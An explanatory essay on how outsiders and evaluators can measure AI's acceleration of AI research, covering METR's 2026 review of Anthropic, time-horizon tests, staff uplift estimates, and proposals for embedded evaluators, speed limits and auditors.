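Outsiders can check whether discoveries are arriving faster without knowing what humans and AI each contributed. In August 2026, METR's staff looked for a change around the start of the year in every public data series they could find. Unlike disclosure statements, this method can pick up the effects of AI use that nobody admits to.

The clearest change was in computer security. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 security flaws in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by August 5. Microsoft's count was on course for about 2.5 times its 2025 total, but only 1.3% of its 2026 flaws showed any sign that AI had helped find them. AI may well have helped find many of the others, or people may have searched harder because they feared AI-assisted attackers. The trend alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. The number of flaws that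 attackers were known to have exploited grew much more slowly.

METR also found some acceleration in mathematics, though it was harder to measure. It found no clear acceleration in seven series that track the efficiency of algorithms. Two of these follow competitions that are close to the work of AI companies, one to train a small language model as quickly as possible and the other to do the same with an image classifier. AI systems have contributed to both, including an image classifier record that cut the previous time by about 23%, but such gains aren't unusually large by historical standards.

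This is weak evidence that AI isn't speeding up research inside the companies. As METR points out, AI companies may be finding more efficient algorithms at an increasing rate and not telling anyone. A security researcher who finds a flaw usually has to report it so that someone can fix it, but a company that finds a cheaper way to train models has good reason to keep it secret.

Outsiders can also track how fast AI models improve. Epoch AI examined several measures of capability and found that progress had accelerated on three, which mostly concern programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, so companies can easily train models on them. The acceleration might therefore have come from a new training method that people invented with little help from AI.

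### Code written and software released

OpenAI develops Codex, its coding agent, partly in public. For *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI analyzed the work of 41 core contributors to the public code. Language models estimated how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, 8% of the days on which people contributed in the second quarter of 2026 contained more than 24 hours' worth of work, up from 2% a year earlier.

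Nobody can do 24 hours of work in a day unaided, so this looks like strong evidence of uplift. But if someone spends a week on a change and submits it on Friday, all of that work will appear to have been done on Friday. This may explain some of the 2%, but it is a less convincing explanation for the increase unless people also changed how they submit work. The estimates could also be too high if AI writes longer code than an engineer would have needed. Codex is a product built on OpenAI's models, so its code is weak evidence of how fast the company is improving the models.

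More code doesn't always lead to more finished software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had told its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests, or proposed code changes, doubled per developer, but developers under such an order might split their work into smaller pieces. They might also submit worse code, though the share of changes that the firm later undid didn't rise, which is some evidence against that.

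According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. If we take the 180% at face value, coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as frequent. The bottleneck formula would give this result if coding were about 36% of the work of producing a release. The real explanation is probably more complicated, but an outsider who saw only the coding figure would greatly overestimate the effect on releases.

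Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to estimate researchers' uplift from the amount of code that Anthropic reports producing, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. One reader commented that if coding used to take half of people's time, and each piece of code still needs the same amount of other work, then even instant coding could only double the amount of code. A company that reports a much larger increase must be producing code that needs less of the other work, perhaps because it tests ideas it would once have skipped.

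### Testing the models

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by testing AI systems directly on research tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured the time horizons of public models for METR. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, they reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and METR estimated that they were doubling about every 3.6 months.

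A model with a 27-hour horizon can save a researcher much less than 27 hours on a task of that length. Suppose she spends three hours checking its answer, and half the time the answer is wrong and useless, so she does the work herself. On average she spends 3 + 0.5 × 27 = 16.5 hours, which makes her about 1.6 times as fast. She would save far more time if a computer checked the answers and the model could keep trying, so the uplift depends heavily on how she and her colleagues organize the work.

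Models also did worse on the parts of research that are hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of them useful. In another test, models judged philosophical arguments worse than people did. If AI remains weak at choosing what to work on, that choice becomes the bottleneck in research.

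These tests leave people out and cover only public models. An outsider can reasonably treat the results as a minimum for the models inside a company, but has no good way to estimate how much better the internal models are.

### Asking the staff

Staff at AI companies can see both the unreleased models and the work. According to Cotra, Anthropic staff say informally that internal models now give them about a 12x uplift.

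When staff say how many times faster AI makes them, it is hard to know what they mean. A programmer thinking of coding tasks might honestly answer 12, but if coding is half her work and AI helps with nothing else, she is only 1.85 times as fast overall. METR criticized Anthropic's earlier staff survey for the number of people asked, the lack of detail in the questions and the way they were framed. It also cited its own research on how badly people answer such surveys. The developers in METR's first trial did misjudge AI's effect on their own speed.

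Forecasters still use self-reports because they have little other evidence. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) took the speed-up that AI gives software engineers at AI companies, subtracted 1, and estimated how long the result takes to double. An increase in the speed-up from 1.5x to 2x is therefore one doubling, and an increase from 2x to 3x is another.

This method still works fairly well when people exaggerate by a constant factor. If they always report twice the true gain, the doubling time is still right, and a forecast based on it will be early by one doubling time. The method does much worse if the exaggeration grows. If people get more enthusiastic with each new model, their growing enthusiasm will account for part of the trend.

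### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In the best attempt so far to measure the speed-up at an AI company, Anthropic invited METR to review internal data and interview employees, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time on the review from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

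METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores. That index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

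METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this guess, because Anthropic had the right to remove any private information from the report. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed what it could and couldn't discuss. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the question.

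Cotra works backward from the doubling to estimate how much AI must be helping researchers. Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better algorithms. Suppose each accounts for half of the usual progress, and computing power keeps growing as before. Then algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.

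Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of each. If computing power stays the same, tripling the rate of progress requires nine times as much effective work from researchers. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra gets a range of 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks the uplift needed today may be about 10 times.

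That is close to the 12 that staff report, but the match offers only limited reassurance. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments. Counting the growth in computing power separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

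Tadepalli uses a similar model, in which progress on algorithms is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling the rate of progress takes 3.5 times as much labor if research compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubles. The same observed acceleration therefore implies a different uplift depending on how much research compute grew, which the company knows and the public doesn't.

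Anthropic might also have bought the extra computing power only because AI had made its researchers able to use it. In that case, without AI, Anthropic wouldn't have had the extra computing power either. METR's 80% and Tadepalli's figure could then both be reasonable answers to slightly different questions, because AI and computing power produce more together than separately, like the mathematician and the AI system who together solved 80% of their problems.

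*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) notes that some of the recent progress may also have come from AI research getting easier. For example, training models by trial and error on checkable tasks turned out to work very well. The less we think AI helped the researchers, the more of the acceleration we have to explain in some other way.

People have already changed important forecasts because of METR's figures, although only METR and Anthropic have seen the most informative evidence behind them. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, conclude that AI alone has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. That is about what we get by multiplying METR's 90% increase by 0.8. But with METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3, the same calculation gives about 1.2 to 2.6. The forecasters now expect AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027,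 unless companies deliberately slow down, and name METR's report as their biggest single reason. Three months earlier, their model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November.

### Embedded evaluators and hired auditors

In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed making this kind of access permanent (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Every leading AI company would give a team of outside evaluators access like an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and he committed Anthropic to the plan regardless of what other companies did.

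In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation. It has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI without people), and pacing the whole frontier. One suggested speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

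David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that the rules would end up serving the companies they were supposed to restrain. The worry is reasonable for speed limits, since a company that is ahead benefits if everyone has to slow down. It is less convincing as an objection to evaluators, who would mostly learn embarrassing things about the leading companies, although small competitors might struggle with the cost.

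Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made the proposal. METR's experience lends this objection some support, because the company it was assessing decided which evidence the public could see.

The US government has chosen a voluntary approach, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed in September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*,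 reports that the companies are due to have outside auditors by December 31 and control standards and board reviews in January.

Neither these descriptions of the accord nor Amodei's five principles include a duty to keep process records. Auditors could confirm that a company has good controls and follows them without finding out how much of its research AI did. The companies will also choose and pay their own auditors, as companies do in financial auditing, whereas METR accepted no fee. Amodei's evaluators would get closer to finding out AI's share of the research, because they could look at training processes and talk to the people involved. However, they would still be limited, as employees are, to the records the company had kept and what people remembered.

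The proposed waiting period could provide some of the missing evidence. A company could give a much stronger model to a random half of its research teams after 60 days and to the rest after 90, and evaluators could compare the two halves during the month in between. The result would probably understate the uplift, because a month is short for research and teams would share discoveries, but it would still be better evidence than asking people how much faster they feel.

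A rule could also require companies to record how much computing power they use for research each month, how many researchers they have, and which models those researchers can use. Companies would object to publishing all of this, but they could give evaluators the full records and publish only how much the figures had grown. The growth in research compute alone would help settle the disagreement between METR and Tadepalli, and competitors would learn little from it about how Anthropic trains its models.
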